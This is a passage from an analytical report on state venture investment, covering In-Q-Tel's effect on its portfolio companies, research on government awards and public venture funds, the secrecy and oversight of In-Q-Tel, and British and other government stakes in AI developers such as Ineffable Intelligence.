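Other companies, such as the virtual-reality company Forterra, turned more plainly toward the military. A better-documented example is Sonitus Medical, which developed a wireless communicator that sits in the mouth and carries sound through a tooth. According to Coster, the company had raised $67 million from other investors, including the venture fund of the drug maker Novartis, before In-Q-Tel invested in 2009. Integrated Tactical Technologies now sells the device as the Molar Mic. Its head, Peter Hadrovic, told German that the device would not exist without In-Q-Tel. His ideal customers work in national security, and he cannot say who is buying it.

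Bounce Imaging makes a camera-covered ball that police or soldiers can throw into a room before they enter. In its early days, the company had about 10 employees and $1 million a year in business, and around 100 American law enforcement agencies were trying out the ball. The company told German that it would not have won a defence contract without In-Q-Tel's help.

| Company | Starting point | Later position | Direction |
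|---|---|---|---|
| Keyhole | A mapping tool for a Pentagon agency | Google Earth, for the general public | Toward civilian use |
| Palantir | Software with roots in PayPal's fraud detection | Slightly more than half of revenue from governments (2024) | Toward security work at first, then in both directions |
| Forterra | Virtual reality | Military work | Toward military use |
| Sonitus Medical | A communicator with backing from medical investors | A microphone for national security users | Toward military use |
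| Bounce Imaging | A throwable camera for police | A defence contract as well | Toward military use |

These cases suggest that a company's direction depends heavily on the size of its civilian market. Almost anyone can use an online map, but the Molar Mic and the throwable camera each cost more than $5,000, probably too much for most consumers. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a small state investment would be unlikely to shift a company with hundreds of millions of civilian users far toward military work. But five companies are too few to establish a pattern, especially since journalists tend to write about the ones with the best stories.

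### Did In-Q-Tel cause the change, or choose well?

A fund that picks good companies will appear to have improved them. According to German, In-Q-Tel had invested in 32 of the 100 companies in a 2025 ranking of the fastest-growing venture-backed American defence start-ups, far more than any other fund. This could reflect good judgement, useful help or simply the large number of companies it had backed. By then the total was more than 800, so the 32 were at most 4 per cent of its investments.

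Some of the companies in the 2004 interviews already had a major investor or government customers before In-Q-Tel got involved. One had tried several times to interest In-Q-Tel and failed, but In-Q-Tel came back after Kleiner Perkins, a leading Silicon Valley venture fund, invested in the company. The manager believed that Kleiner's decision had caught In-Q-Tel's attention. Two other companies already had contracts with intelligence agencies, and the agencies sent them to In-Q-Tel to get funding for changes to their products, so in those two cases the government customer led to the investment.

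Timing makes it even harder to tell whether In-Q-Tel's backing leads companies to seek government customers. Its investment in one company closed about two months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which sharply increased intelligence agencies' demand for that company's kind of software. An executive at the company told Belko that it might have turned to the government market anyway, and that there was no way to know.

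The same caution applies to the $40 of private money that In-Q-Tel reports for each dollar of its own. The ratio is only a correlation and does not show which money came first. At Sonitus Medical, other investors put in $67 million before In-Q-Tel invested. If In-Q-Tel put in its usual $1 million to $3 million, private investors had already supplied $22 to $67 for each of its dollars, and In-Q-Tel had attracted none of that money. But the company that raised $11 million said In-Q-Tel's vetting had helped it get a good price for its shares, and another executive found that venture funds were readier to take a meeting once In-Q-Tel had invested. These accounts are believable, but a founder who has just raised money cannot easily know what would have happened without In-Q-Tel.

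A company's success can have several plausible causes. In-Q-Tel was an early backer of the weapons maker Anduril. Anduril's first contract with the US government was a small Air Force research award in 2019, and by 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. In-Q-Tel, the Air Force programme and Anduril's private investors may each have been responsible for that growth.

To separate the effect of funding from the investor's choice of promising companies, a researcher needs to compare funded companies with equally promising ones that did not get the money. In-Q-Tel does not publish a list of companies it almost funded, but the Air Force keeps scores for everyone who applies for its research awards, including unsuccessful applicants.

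### What happened to companies that narrowly won

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, used those scores to study awards to small businesses. Three officials score each application independently, and the Air Force funds the applications above a line that depends on its budget. A company just above the line is much like one just below it, so any later difference between them is probably an effect of the award. The main sample is 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

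The Air Force was running two types of competition at the time. In the conventional type it specified, sometimes in great detail, the technology it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the open type a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. A first award was worth about $150,000 in a conventional competition and $50,000 in an open one.

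| Outcome after a first award | Open competition | Conventional competition |
|---|---|---|
| A later defence contract outside the award programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No gain |
| Later venture capital | About 12 points more likely | No gain |
| A later patent | 8.9 points more likely | No gain |
| Another award from the same type of programme | No effect | More likely, though the estimate is imprecise |

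The smaller award had the larger effects, so money was probably not the main cause. Howell and colleagues think that open awards let companies show the military useful applications it had not thought of, and show investors that a very large customer was interested. The companies did not have to give up commercial work, because they were often adapting something they were already developing for private customers. An open award thus made both military sales and private investment more likely, without shifting companies away from either military or commercial work.

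Conventional awards, by contrast, seem to have tied companies to the award programme. Winners became more likely to get another research award but no more likely to sell to the military or attract private investors. Policymakers worry about companies that live on such awards without producing anything people use.

Open competitions also attracted companies that were more often in places such as Silicon Valley and less likely to have sold to the military before. To check whether this explained the results, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before entering an open one. Winning the open award still raised their chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points, after allowing for differences in age, size and technology. The effect on venture capital was no longer clear, so that result may depend more on what sort of company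 applies.

The study's estimate for defence contracts is statistically solid but imprecise, and it applies best to companies near the funding cutoff. One of the researchers, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, and another, Sabrina Howell, was an unpaid government adviser for the project. But the study's design is far stronger than a collection of success stories, and its finding that conventional awards brought no gain is unflattering to the Air Force.

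These were research awards, and the government received no shares, but they can be compared with In-Q-Tel's investments by how much the agency specifies in advance. In-Q-Tel's broad early problem list resembles an open competition, while a work programme with detailed requirements for one office is closer to a conventional one. If the Air Force results apply, a state venture arm helps a small company more by letting it show what it can do than by ordering a special version of its product. That fits what the companies told Belko, who advised the Pentagon not to invest in technology that only a government would buy.

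### Evidence on public shareholders

Publicly funded venture capital is closer to In-Q-Tel in form, because these funds buy shares, but most are meant to promote economic growth and don't supply intelligence agencies. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies in several countries. Those with both public and private venture investors raised more money than those with private investors alone, and much more than those with only public ones. They were also more likely to reach a successful exit, usually a sale or stock-exchange listing. Markets with more public venture money had more venture-backed companies, which suggests that public funds mostly add to private investment rather than replace it.

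This could again be selection, since public funds may join the most promising deals. An earlier working paper with the same title, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010), tested for this with a statistical method that relies on variation in public funding unrelated to a company's hidden quality. The results suggested that selection could not explain the pattern. Companies with a moderate share of public money did better than those with none, but those with a large share did worse. The advantage appeared only with funds that governments supported but did not own outright.

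In-Q-Tel fits the favourable description quite well, since the government funds it but does not own it, and it usually invests alongside private funds. But the result is not universal. In *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008) found evidence, which they called only suggestive, that public funds in Canada displaced private money and gave companies less effective help. A fund's terms and its managers' skill seem to matter more than whether its money is public.

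### When the government brings data

Access to a government's data may be more useful to an AI company than its money. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. This software needs huge numbers of images of faces from different angles, which Chinese police forces collect. A 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

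Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 companies in the industry, of which 1,095 had received at least one public security contract. Comparing companies with and without contracts would have run into the selection problem again, because the police might choose the best companies, and because a contract also brings money and political connections. They therefore compared companies whose police contracts were in areas with many high-resolution cameras per resident with companies whose police contracts were in areas with few. They then counted the software that each company registered with the government before and after its first contract.

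Companies with contracts in camera-rich areas released about two more commercial software products in the three years after signing than companies with contracts in camera-poor areas. They also released more government software. The two groups had been developing software at a similar pace before the contracts. For example, a company that had trained a program to track faces across police cameras could reuse it in a product that follows shoppers through a store.

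The researchers could not observe how much data each company received, so they counted cameras as an indirect measure. The program they used to sort software by customer was right only about 72 per cent of the time. They tested and ruled out several other explanations, such as better access to capital or local connections. The contracts did not involve shares, so the study does not measure the effect of Chinese state funds that invest in AI companies. It does show that security work can help a civilian business, because the same data, or a model trained on it, can serve both.

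### What could carry over to a large AI developer

A large AI developer already has most of what the 13 companies valued. It can raise billions of dollars from private investors, and every intelligence agency knows its name. An endorsement from In-Q-Tel might reassure a cautious official, but it would do little to persuade a bank or a software company to try a model that its staff already use at home. So the effects that depend on a company being poor or unknown should largely disappear.

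The research on public venture funds is not much help either. It compares companies by whether their investors were public, private or both, but those companies needed venture capital to grow, while a leading AI developer can do without a government's money. The selection problem would also be extreme, because the government would be choosing a company already considered successful worldwide. The company's later growth would therefore be very weak evidence that the state's investment had helped.

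Drift in revenue would probably be small as well. A work programme of $5 million, the most that In-Q-Tel now offers, would be 0.025 per cent of a developer's revenue if it earned $20 billion a year. Even $1 billion a year in military contracts would be only 5 per cent. A developer could still change in ways that its revenue would not show, for instance by obtaining security clearances for a few hundred engineers and building a separate version of its model for intelligence work. Clearances and special features would therefore be better early signs of drift than the company's accounts.

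Frontier AI developers could also benefit from the feedback of secret users, which is hard to buy elsewhere. A developer does not know how an intelligence analyst works with classified reports, or where its model fails at that work, unless an agency shows it. Palantir's trials with the CIA are the closest precedent. The Air Force results suggest that such contact is most useful when the agency lets the company propose uses rather than just handing it a specification. But the companies in those results had about 20 employees on average, and a developer with thousands of staff and many large customers has other ways to find out what its product is good for.

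Data is the form of government support most likely to change an AI company's products. The Chinese companies gained from police images because nobody else had anything comparable, and even a rich company may lack such data. Health records, satellite pictures and intelligence reports might be just as valuable to a developer that has already used most of the public internet. Any benefit to its civilian products would depend on the contract, which could forbid the company to train its general models on the government's data or to reuse what it learned. A government can provide both data and feedback through an ordinary purchase contract, without owning shares in the company.

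## How secret are these investments, and who checks them?

In-Q-Tel names most of the companies it backs, but it seldom reveals how much it invested, which government office uses a product or what changes that office requested. The CIA and the congressional intelligence committees can find out much more, but they do most of their checking in private. Everyone else depends on tax filings, news reports and occasional leaks.

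### What In-Q-Tel keeps secret

A state venture arm can hide that an investment exists, how large it is, who in government uses the product, and what the company built for them. In-Q-Tel has hidden all of these at times, some more consistently than others.

By 2016 In-Q-Tel had made 325 investments and kept more than 100 of them secret, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that year. Some names had already come out in April, when the news site The Intercept obtained a brochure from In-Q-Tel's summit for chief executives (Zarya, 2016, *These Hot Tech Companies Are in the CIA's Secret Investment Portfolio*). The brochure revealed 38 companies whose In-Q-Tel funding had not been public, and several of them worked on mining and monitoring social media, according to Truthdig's *New Document Shows the CIA Is Investing in Data-Mining Firms*. Executives at the summit could presumably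 read the brochure, so In-Q-Tel was probably guarding these names less closely than an intelligence agency guards its own secrets.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that In-Q-Tel announced its 800th investment in April 2025 and released details of its portfolio. Three months later, German wrote that some of its companies were still secret.

The amounts invested are harder to learn than the names of the companies. In-Q-Tel invested in Bounce Imaging, the maker of the throwable camera, in 2018, but neither side has disclosed how much. In-Q-Tel also declined to discuss its total spending with German, so he estimated it from tax filings. Outsiders can use these filings to estimate what In-Q-Tel spends in a year, but usually not what it paid for a particular stake.

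There are exceptions. In-Q-Tel's filing for 2020 recorded a $1.6 million payment for technical development work to Wickr, which makes an encrypted messaging app. In *The CIA's venture capital firm has been busy lately*, Dugan (2021) pointed out that Wickr was not on In-Q-Tel's website. The filing listed Wickr as a vendor, so it did not show whether In-Q-Tel also owned shares in the company.

Government customers are often secret even when the investment is public. Peter Hadrovic, whose company makes the Molar Mic, told German that he was "not selling it to anybody who I can say I'm selling it to", although a small company would normally welcome free publicity in a business magazine. Bounce Imaging names the US Special Operations Command as a user of its camera, but not the units within it. When customers are secret, outsiders cannot calculate what share of a company's revenue comes from security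 work, so dual-use drift is hardest to measure in the companies where it may be greatest.

It is hardest to discover what a company built for an agency. The Wickr filing gives the price of the development work but does not describe it. In 2001 In-Q-Tel took part only in unclassified projects, according to Business Executives for National Security, so the software was not officially secret. The secrecy began when an agency installed the product and used it on its own data. The company's engineers could not normally see the agency's systems, so they might not know exactly what their product was doing there.

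A state stake in a frontier AI developer would be much harder to hide. A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $500 billion would be worth $25 billion, and other shareholders and legislators would be unlikely to overlook it. A special version of the company's model for an intelligence agency would be easier to conceal, since it requires only a contract and some engineers with security clearances. The public might therefore know exactly how much of the company the government owned but very little about what it had asked the company to build.

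### Trustees with interests in the companies

The 2016 Wall Street Journal investigation also found that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's 11 trustees had connections to companies it had funded (summarised in Szoldra, *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups*). A trustee had a financial stake in at least 17 investments, and in three cases a trustee sat on the boards of both In-Q-Tel and the company. In-Q-Tel was then investing more than $100 million of public money a year.

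Seventeen investments are about 5 per cent of 325. But reporters could check only the companies whose names they knew, and more than 100 of the investments were secret, so the true number may be higher. If all 17 were among the 225 or so public investments, the rate for that group was nearly 8 per cent.

These connections do not prove that any trustee influenced a deal. In-Q-Tel's rules allow trustees to recommend a company in which they have an interest, but they must disclose that interest to In-Q-Tel and the CIA and stay out of the review and the vote. This keeps trustees from approving their own deals, but a recommendation alone can help a company. In-Q-Tel's staff look into many companies each year and may well pay more attention to one that a trustee has suggested.

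Other venture funds often invest in companies that In-Q-Tel has backed, so even a small In-Q-Tel investment could raise the value of shares that a trustee already held. In-Q-Tel paid one trustee $35,000 in 2020 for about five hours of work a week, according to Dugan. A venture capitalist on the board could gain far more than that from one successful company.

In-Q-Tel replied that such conflicts are difficult to avoid because it needs people with deep connections in the technology industry to find the best products. This is a reasonable defence of having venture capitalists on the board, but it doesn't explain why trustees should disclose their interests only to In-Q-Tel and the CIA. For investments that are already public, In-Q-Tel could name any trustee who withdrew from the decision. This would reveal nothing about the government customer.

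Sue Gordon, the former CIA officer who got In-Q-Tel running, complained to German that reporters write about the chief executive's pay but not about "what exists because of it", meaning the products In-Q-Tel made possible. She has a point, but reporters find the pay easier to write about partly because of secrecy about customers and products.

### Reinert's case against CIA venture capital

In the law journal article *In-Q-Tel*, Reinert (2013) argued that the CIA should work with private companies but should not sponsor a venture capital firm. He thought the CIA was poorly equipped for the business and that government shareholdings raised ethical problems and exposed the United States to needless disputes abroad. The 2001 panel had concluded that In-Q-Tel's potential advantages outweighed its risks.

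Reinert's doubts about In-Q-Tel's competence have held up least well. Reinert worried that it would lose talented people over pay. Its chief executive earned $965,023 in 2010, while the managing partner of a successful Silicon Valley fund might earn $1 million to $5 million before bonuses. By 2020 the chief executive's pay had risen to more than $2 million. Reinert also reports that Gilman Louie, In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, claimed a cumulative return of 26 per cent up to late 2005. If that is accurate, In-Q-Tel was not a hopeless investor, but it does not regularly publish its results, so outsiders cannot verify Louie's figure.

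To illustrate the danger of foreign disputes, Reinert described In-Q-Tel's 2006 investment in a data company that operated in Chicago, Toronto, London and Sydney. Canadian hospitals used its software to track patients' medical records, and Ontario's government investigated whether the CIA could see those records. The investigation ended with reassurance that the CIA was not using the investment to read them. Reinert asked what would have happened if the company had supplied clients in China.

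He proposed that In-Q-Tel stop buying shares and pay only for licences and development work. Shares accounted for 15 to 20 per cent of the money in a typical deal, so most of its activity could continue. He cited a survey of 34 In-Q-Tel companies in which only about a third considered the share purchase highly or extremely important for developing their technology, and about 59 per cent said they would very likely have found enough money without In-Q-Tel.

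The survey is good evidence that many companies did not need In-Q-Tel as a shareholder, but the shares may still have been useful to the government. Reinert himself quotes an In-Q-Tel director who said in 2004 that a mere customer is often the last to know when something is going wrong at a company. An agency that relies on a small supplier may want the earlier warning it could get as a shareholder, even if the supplier has plenty of cash.

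Giving up shares would also reassure foreign governments less than Reinert suggests. Ontario was worried about access to medical records, and a CIA-funded development contract with the same company could have caused the same worry. In another of his examples, a South Korean nominee for minister faced questions about his loyalty in 2013, partly because he had been a director of In-Q-Tel. His work there would have raised those questions whether or not In-Q-Tel bought shares. Licences and development contracts can lead to disputes over patents and payment too.

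Reinert also wanted the CIA's liaison office to give up its observer seat on In-Q-Tel's board because he thought the seat gave the CIA control. But the CIA's power comes far more from its annual funding. Removing the observer might make In-Q-Tel look a little more independent, but it would also remove someone who can watch its trustees, even though Reinert complained that In-Q-Tel gets too little scrutiny.

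That is Reinert's strongest complaint. The 2001 panel judged In-Q-Tel when it was two years old, and called for a full assessment when the charter expired in July 2004. The CIA extended the charter without one, and Reinert found that no independent panel had fully assessed In-Q-Tel since. He had ten more years of history to work with, but his own evidence was not much better than the panel's. His latest figure for In-Q-Tel's yearly investment budget, about $37 million, came from a 2005 newspaper article. By 2013 there was still too little public evidence to show whether the panel's forecast was right.

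### Who can see what

Several bodies can check In-Q-Tel, but those with the best access report mainly to other officials.

| Check | What it can see | What it can miss | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | The secret budget, and what the CIA tells them | Individual deals, unless members ask | Members and cleared staff |
| CIA inspector general | CIA records and In-Q-Tel's internal controls | Probably the accounts of the companies it backs | The CIA's director and the committees |
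| CIA liaison office, under the annual contract | Planned deals and their terms | Company papers that confidentiality clauses protect | The CIA |
| Tax filings | Total assets, top salaries and some payments | Most individual investments, customers and products | Anyone |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Records that a federal agency holds | In-Q-Tel's own files, and whatever the agency withholds | Anyone |

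The congressional committees have the most power because they can change the law and the budget. They set intelligence spending for 2026 in a classified schedule that has the force of law, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. They can therefore raise funding, cut it or attach conditions without the public seeing the figures. Congress also used its power openly when it ordered the 2001 study.

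Congress paid the most attention to In-Q-Tel at the beginning. By August 2001, the independent panel, the CIA's inspector general, an outside auditing firm and the House Appropriations Committee had all reviewed it. The panel's chairman called these reviews "potentially excessive", according to Route Fifty. The panel recommended no further reviews before 2004 beyond required audits and oversight.

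No public audit of In-Q-Tel, or public hearing devoted to it, appears to have taken place in 2025 or 2026, although the committees could have examined it in private. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that emphasises financial accountability and changes to oversight across the intelligence agencies, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). The agreement In-Q-Tel made with the Pentagon in October 2026 also gives the defence committees a reason to take an interest. They would have to coordinate with the intelligence committees, because otherwise each group might assume that the other was overseeing In-Q-Tel.

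The inspector general is the CIA's internal watchdog. Until 1990, the CIA's director could dismiss the inspector general at will, as *One Lantern in the Darkest Night* recounts. Congress made the office more independent after the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua. The president now appoints the inspector general with the Senate's approval. The inspector general can start investigations without a request from the director, and must report problems and disputes with the director to the congressional committees.

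In early 2001, at Congress's request, the CIA inspector general's staff audited In-Q-Tel's financial and managerial controls. They found the controls effective overall, but wanted In-Q-Tel to improve how it handled contracts, equipment and corporate security, according to the CIA Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2001). They also told the CIA to improve its own security in dealing with In-Q-Tel and to plan how it would bring the new technology into the agency. The audit shows that the inspector general could examine In-Q-Tel closely and criticise both In-Q-Tel and the CIA.

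The inspector general's office did want In-Q-Tel to succeed, however. L. Britt Snider, who retired as inspector general in January 2001, wrote in his last report, the CIA Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2000), that In-Q-Tel "simply has to succeed" and that the CIA's managers and overseers had to make it work. He explained that the information technology industry thrives on transparency while "we thrive on secrecy", so the CIA needed a way to work with the industry without imposing the agency's habits on it. The audit came out after he left, and its criticisms suggest that his enthusiasm did not stop his former staff from finding faults.

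Of these checks, only the CIA's liaison office routinely works in advance, because it can see deals before they close. The 2001 panel thought the office put more effort into overseeing In-Q-Tel than into introducing it to possible users. The CIA also contributes to a yearly performance score that In-Q-Tel's pay committee sets for the organisation, as Reinert found in In-Q-Tel's tax filing for 2010. But the CIA is In-Q-Tel's founding customer and has its own reasons to present the venture as a success.

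Two of In-Q-Tel's early advantages also weakened outside scrutiny. It did not have to follow federal purchasing rules, which normally require civilian agencies to advertise large contracts and publish the winners. It could also receive money that did not expire at the end of a budget year. Congress and the CIA can still cut new funding, but In-Q-Tel's reserves would reduce the effect.

The US Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request records from federal agencies. It also covers corporations that the government controls, but In-Q-Tel is a private nonprofit with its own trustees, so the act probably does not apply to it directly. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that research data held by a privately run organisation did not become agency records just because a federal grant had paid for them. People can still ask the CIA for records that the agency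 itself holds, such as its contract with In-Q-Tel or reports on In-Q-Tel's investments. The CIA may withhold classified information, intelligence sources and methods, or a company's confidential business data.

In 2012 John Stanton used the act to request a list of everyone who had received money from In-Q-Tel, with approximate amounts. His request, *In-Q-Tel Investments*, asked for no detail about the products. The exemptions could apply even to this list, because the CIA could argue that a company's name reveals what CIA officers use.

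The inspector general's 2001 report gives an idea of what a request can achieve. The CIA approved it for release in February 2010, more than eight years after the acting inspector general signed it. The CIA released the overall verdict on In-Q-Tel but withheld the pages with details of the audits, so readers can learn that In-Q-Tel had weaknesses in contracting and security, but not what they were.

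A government could avoid some of these gaps by investing directly. A 2025 bill proposed a fund under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to help companies turn research into working products. According to LegisTrack, a site that summarises legislation, the fund could have bought shares, but it would have held no more than $75 million at a time and reported every year to the intelligence committees. Those reports were for the committees rather than the public. The public could have requested the fund's files because they would have belonged to a federal agency, but secrecy exemptions would still have applied.

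Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund is also closer to the government than In-Q-Tel is. The British Business Bank, which helps to run it, is a state-owned company, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to it. But the act exempts information that comes from the intelligence services or relates to them, which could cover much of what outsiders would most want to know. British companies must also name their shareholders in a public register, whereas Delaware, where many American start-ups are incorporated, has no such requirement. A direct investment in a British company should therefore appear in the register, at least under the name of the entity that holds the shares. If the money goes through a private fund, the register may show only that fund. Neither country requires a company's public filings to say which intelligence agency uses its product.

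## Which democracies already own shares in AI developers?

Britain and France own small stakes in companies that build or aim to build AI at or near the frontier, and India has reportedly agreed to take one. The United States has held shares in AI companies for longer, through In-Q-Tel, but none of its announced holdings is a frontier AI developer. Most of these investors are growth funds or public banks rather than intelligence services, and none has announced having rights that would give it control.

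| Investor | AI company | Who stands behind the investor | Intelligence or defence role | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund (Britain) | Ineffable Intelligence | The science ministry at first, now the Cabinet Office | None announced for this stake | The usual range of investments, but not this amount |
| British Business Bank | Ineffable Intelligence | The business ministry | None announced for this stake | The amount, $20 million |
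| Bpifrance (France) | Mistral | The economy ministry and a public savings institution | Mistral supplies the armed forces under a separate contract | The bank's part in funding rounds |
| Indian government (reported) | Sarvam | The electronics and IT ministry | None announced | Shares in return for computing time |
| In-Q-Tel (United States) | Databricks, Deepgram and reportedly Odyssey | The CIA and other agencies | Yes | That the investments exist |

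### Who runs Britain's fund

The British government launched the Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 with £500 million. The autumn Budget added £140 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). The fund is a state venture arm, but its main purpose is to help AI companies grow in Britain rather than to equip a particular agency.

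Sovereign AI's leaders come from private venture capital. Its chair, James Wise, is a partner at the investment firm Balderton Capital. Suzanne Ashman, who spent ten years investing in British start-ups, became managing partner in May (Sovereign AI, 2026). EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) reports that Ashman is the daughter-in-law of the former prime minister Tony Blair. A member of Parliament asked how the government had kept political connections out of the appointment, and the government replied that Ashman had been the strongest of more than 60 candidates.

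Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) states that ministers played no part in the appointment because the job is a civil service post. Ashman must stay out of decisions that involve personal or financial interests. The declaration does not list those interests, so outsiders cannot check whether Ashman follows the rule, much as they cannot check In-Q-Tel's trustees.

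The fund buys shares through British Technology Investments, a company that belonged to the science ministry, according to the AI minister's written answer to Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund* (Narayan, 2026). An investment committee makes nearly all the decisions, but the company's board can make exceptional ones itself. The managing partner chairs the committee, which reports to the board monthly, according to another answer on the website Parallel Parliament (2026).

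At the launch, the technology secretary promised that the committee would choose companies "free from political interference" (Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). The rules keep ministers away from most deals, but the fund is not independent of the state, because a civil servant chairs the committee and a government company owns the shares.

The fund has also moved closer to the centre of government. According to the Institute for Government, a new prime minister broke up the science ministry in summer 2026 and gave responsibility for AI to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Cabinet Office, which also coordinates national security policy, has announced the fund's deals since August.

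### Money, computing time and a place in the next round

The fund usually invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company. It invests alongside private investors on market terms, so it pays roughly what they pay and hopes to make a profit. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, points out that companies do not have to stay in Britain in return. The fund relies instead on making Britain attractive, and offers to pay the legal fees of any foreign start-up that wants to become a British company.

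The British government also offers AI companies things that a private investor cannot. Companies can apply for up to a million free hours on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, in Britain's public supercomputers. Those that receive investment get visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for researchers. In its launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the government also promises help with data and early chances to sell to the government. It offers "routes into new approaches to regulation" as well, though it would also enforce any rules on these companies.

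Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) reports that the first six recipients shared just over 3 million GPU hours of computing time, which the fund valued at £14 million. That is about £4.70 an hour, so the maximum of a million hours is worth about £4.7 million. It would keep 1,000 GPUs busy for six weeks. That is a lot for a company with a dozen employees, but a large developer could use it up in a few days.

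Sovereign AI advertises awards and contracts of up to £10 million, the same as its usual maximum for shares. A company that received the maximum of everything would also get £4.7 million of computing time, so shares would make up only about 40 per cent of the £24.7 million total. Like In-Q-Tel, the fund gives companies much of their support in other forms.

In return for the computing time, the fund has negotiated a right of first refusal with five companies. Such a right normally lets its holder match another investor's offer before the company can accept it. The fund has not published the exact terms, but Kendall said the right applies when the companies raise their next funding round.

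Suppose a company uses £3 million of public computing time to train a model, and private investors then offer to buy shares at £5 each. Under an ordinary right of first refusal, the fund could buy some of those shares at £5. If it had held a warrant from the start to buy at £2, it could have kept the difference. With only the right of first refusal, the public pays full price for any growth that its own computers helped to produce, so the launch announcement's claim that the right ensures "the public captures value from the deployment of national resources" is too strong. The fund gains a chance to invest in companies that might otherwise turn it away, but it profits only if their value keeps rising after it buys.

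Official statements can also be unclear about what each company has received. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that the fund had invested in Cosine, which builds AI models for defence and other sensitive work. The launch announcement lists Cosine only as a recipient of computing time, and the company is not among the five holdings on Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* page. The fund may have bought shares later without announcing it, or the minister may have used "invested" loosely. The difference matters to the public because only shares would bring a vote or part of the profits.

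### A small stake in a company that wants to build superintelligence

The fund has announced stakes in at least seven companies, but only Ineffable Intelligence is clearly a frontier AI developer. The others work in areas such as chips, drug design and software for training military systems.

David Silver, who runs Ineffable, previously led research at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. He used it in AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go. Ineffable aims to create superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by building systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human writing. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, counts the company among the "neolabs", a new generation of frontier AI companies.

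Silver's company aims to be a frontier developer but had no product or revenue in mid-2026, according to Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Forbes article. One investor said Silver's pitch, which had no slides or written plan, raised more questions than it answered. Others were much keener, and in April 2026 the company announced a $1.1 billion seed round, the largest in European history.

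The British Business Bank invested $20 million through its subsidiary British Patient Capital. Other investors included the venture funds Sequoia, Lightspeed and Index, as well as Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Sovereign AI Fund also invested but did not reveal how much. According to the UK government's press release about the deal, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the fund considers such figures commercially sensitive, as most venture funds do.

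This is a weak reason for secrecy here, because the bank, also a public investor, published its figure for the same company in the same round, apparently without harm to anyone. The secrecy may not last anyway, since Ineffable has to name its shareholders in Britain's public register.

Nobody has said what the two public investors paid for their shares in Ineffable, and the price is hard to establish because the company raised the money in two batches. Huxiu reports that Sequoia and others first paid $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. Roughly a month later, investors paid $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, which brought the post-money valuation to $5.1 billion, or about £3.8 billion.

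The bank's $20 million is more than the whole first batch, so if there were only two batches, the bank must have invested at least $9 million at the higher price. If it invested all $20 million at that price, it owns about 0.4 per cent of the company. The table shows what other sums would have bought at the same price.

| Investment at a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion | Share of the company |
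|---|---|
| $3 million, a large In-Q-Tel investment | 0.06 per cent |
| £10 million (about $13 million), the Sovereign AI Fund's usual maximum | 0.26 per cent |
| $20 million, the British Business Bank's investment | 0.4 per cent |
| $510 million | 10 per cent |

The In-Q-Tel figure is generous, because most of the money in such a deal usually pays for a work programme rather than shares. If the Sovereign AI Fund kept to its usual maximum, the two British investors together own less than 0.7 per cent. To own 10 per cent, Britain would have had to spend about £380 million, three-quarters of the fund's original budget, on one company without a product.

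Timing would have mattered far more than the amount invested. An investor who put $1 million into the first batch would have received 1.5 per cent of the company and would still have held about 1.2 per cent after the second, three times the stake that $20 million bought a few weeks later. A public fund that matches market terms therefore needs to know which terms it is matching.

### Why so small a stake brings little influence

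Under British company law, shareholders need at least 5 per cent of the votes to make the directors call a general meeting, and more than 25 per cent to block a change to the company's constitution. With less than 1 per cent, the British investors can do neither alone. They may have negotiated a board observer or information rights, but have announced neither. Investors who supplied about 97 per cent of the money would have had little reason to give the state a veto.

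Any influence would therefore have to come from what the government provides besides capital, most obviously computing time. Sovereign AI (2026) includes Ineffable among the start-ups it supports with supercomputer access, visas and other state help. A company that depends on public computers has good reason to keep officials happy, since they can refuse its next application. Officials may also learn more from the application than a shareholder would. The fund judges applicants partly on technical quality and on how much computing they need, which is hard to do without knowing what they plan to build.

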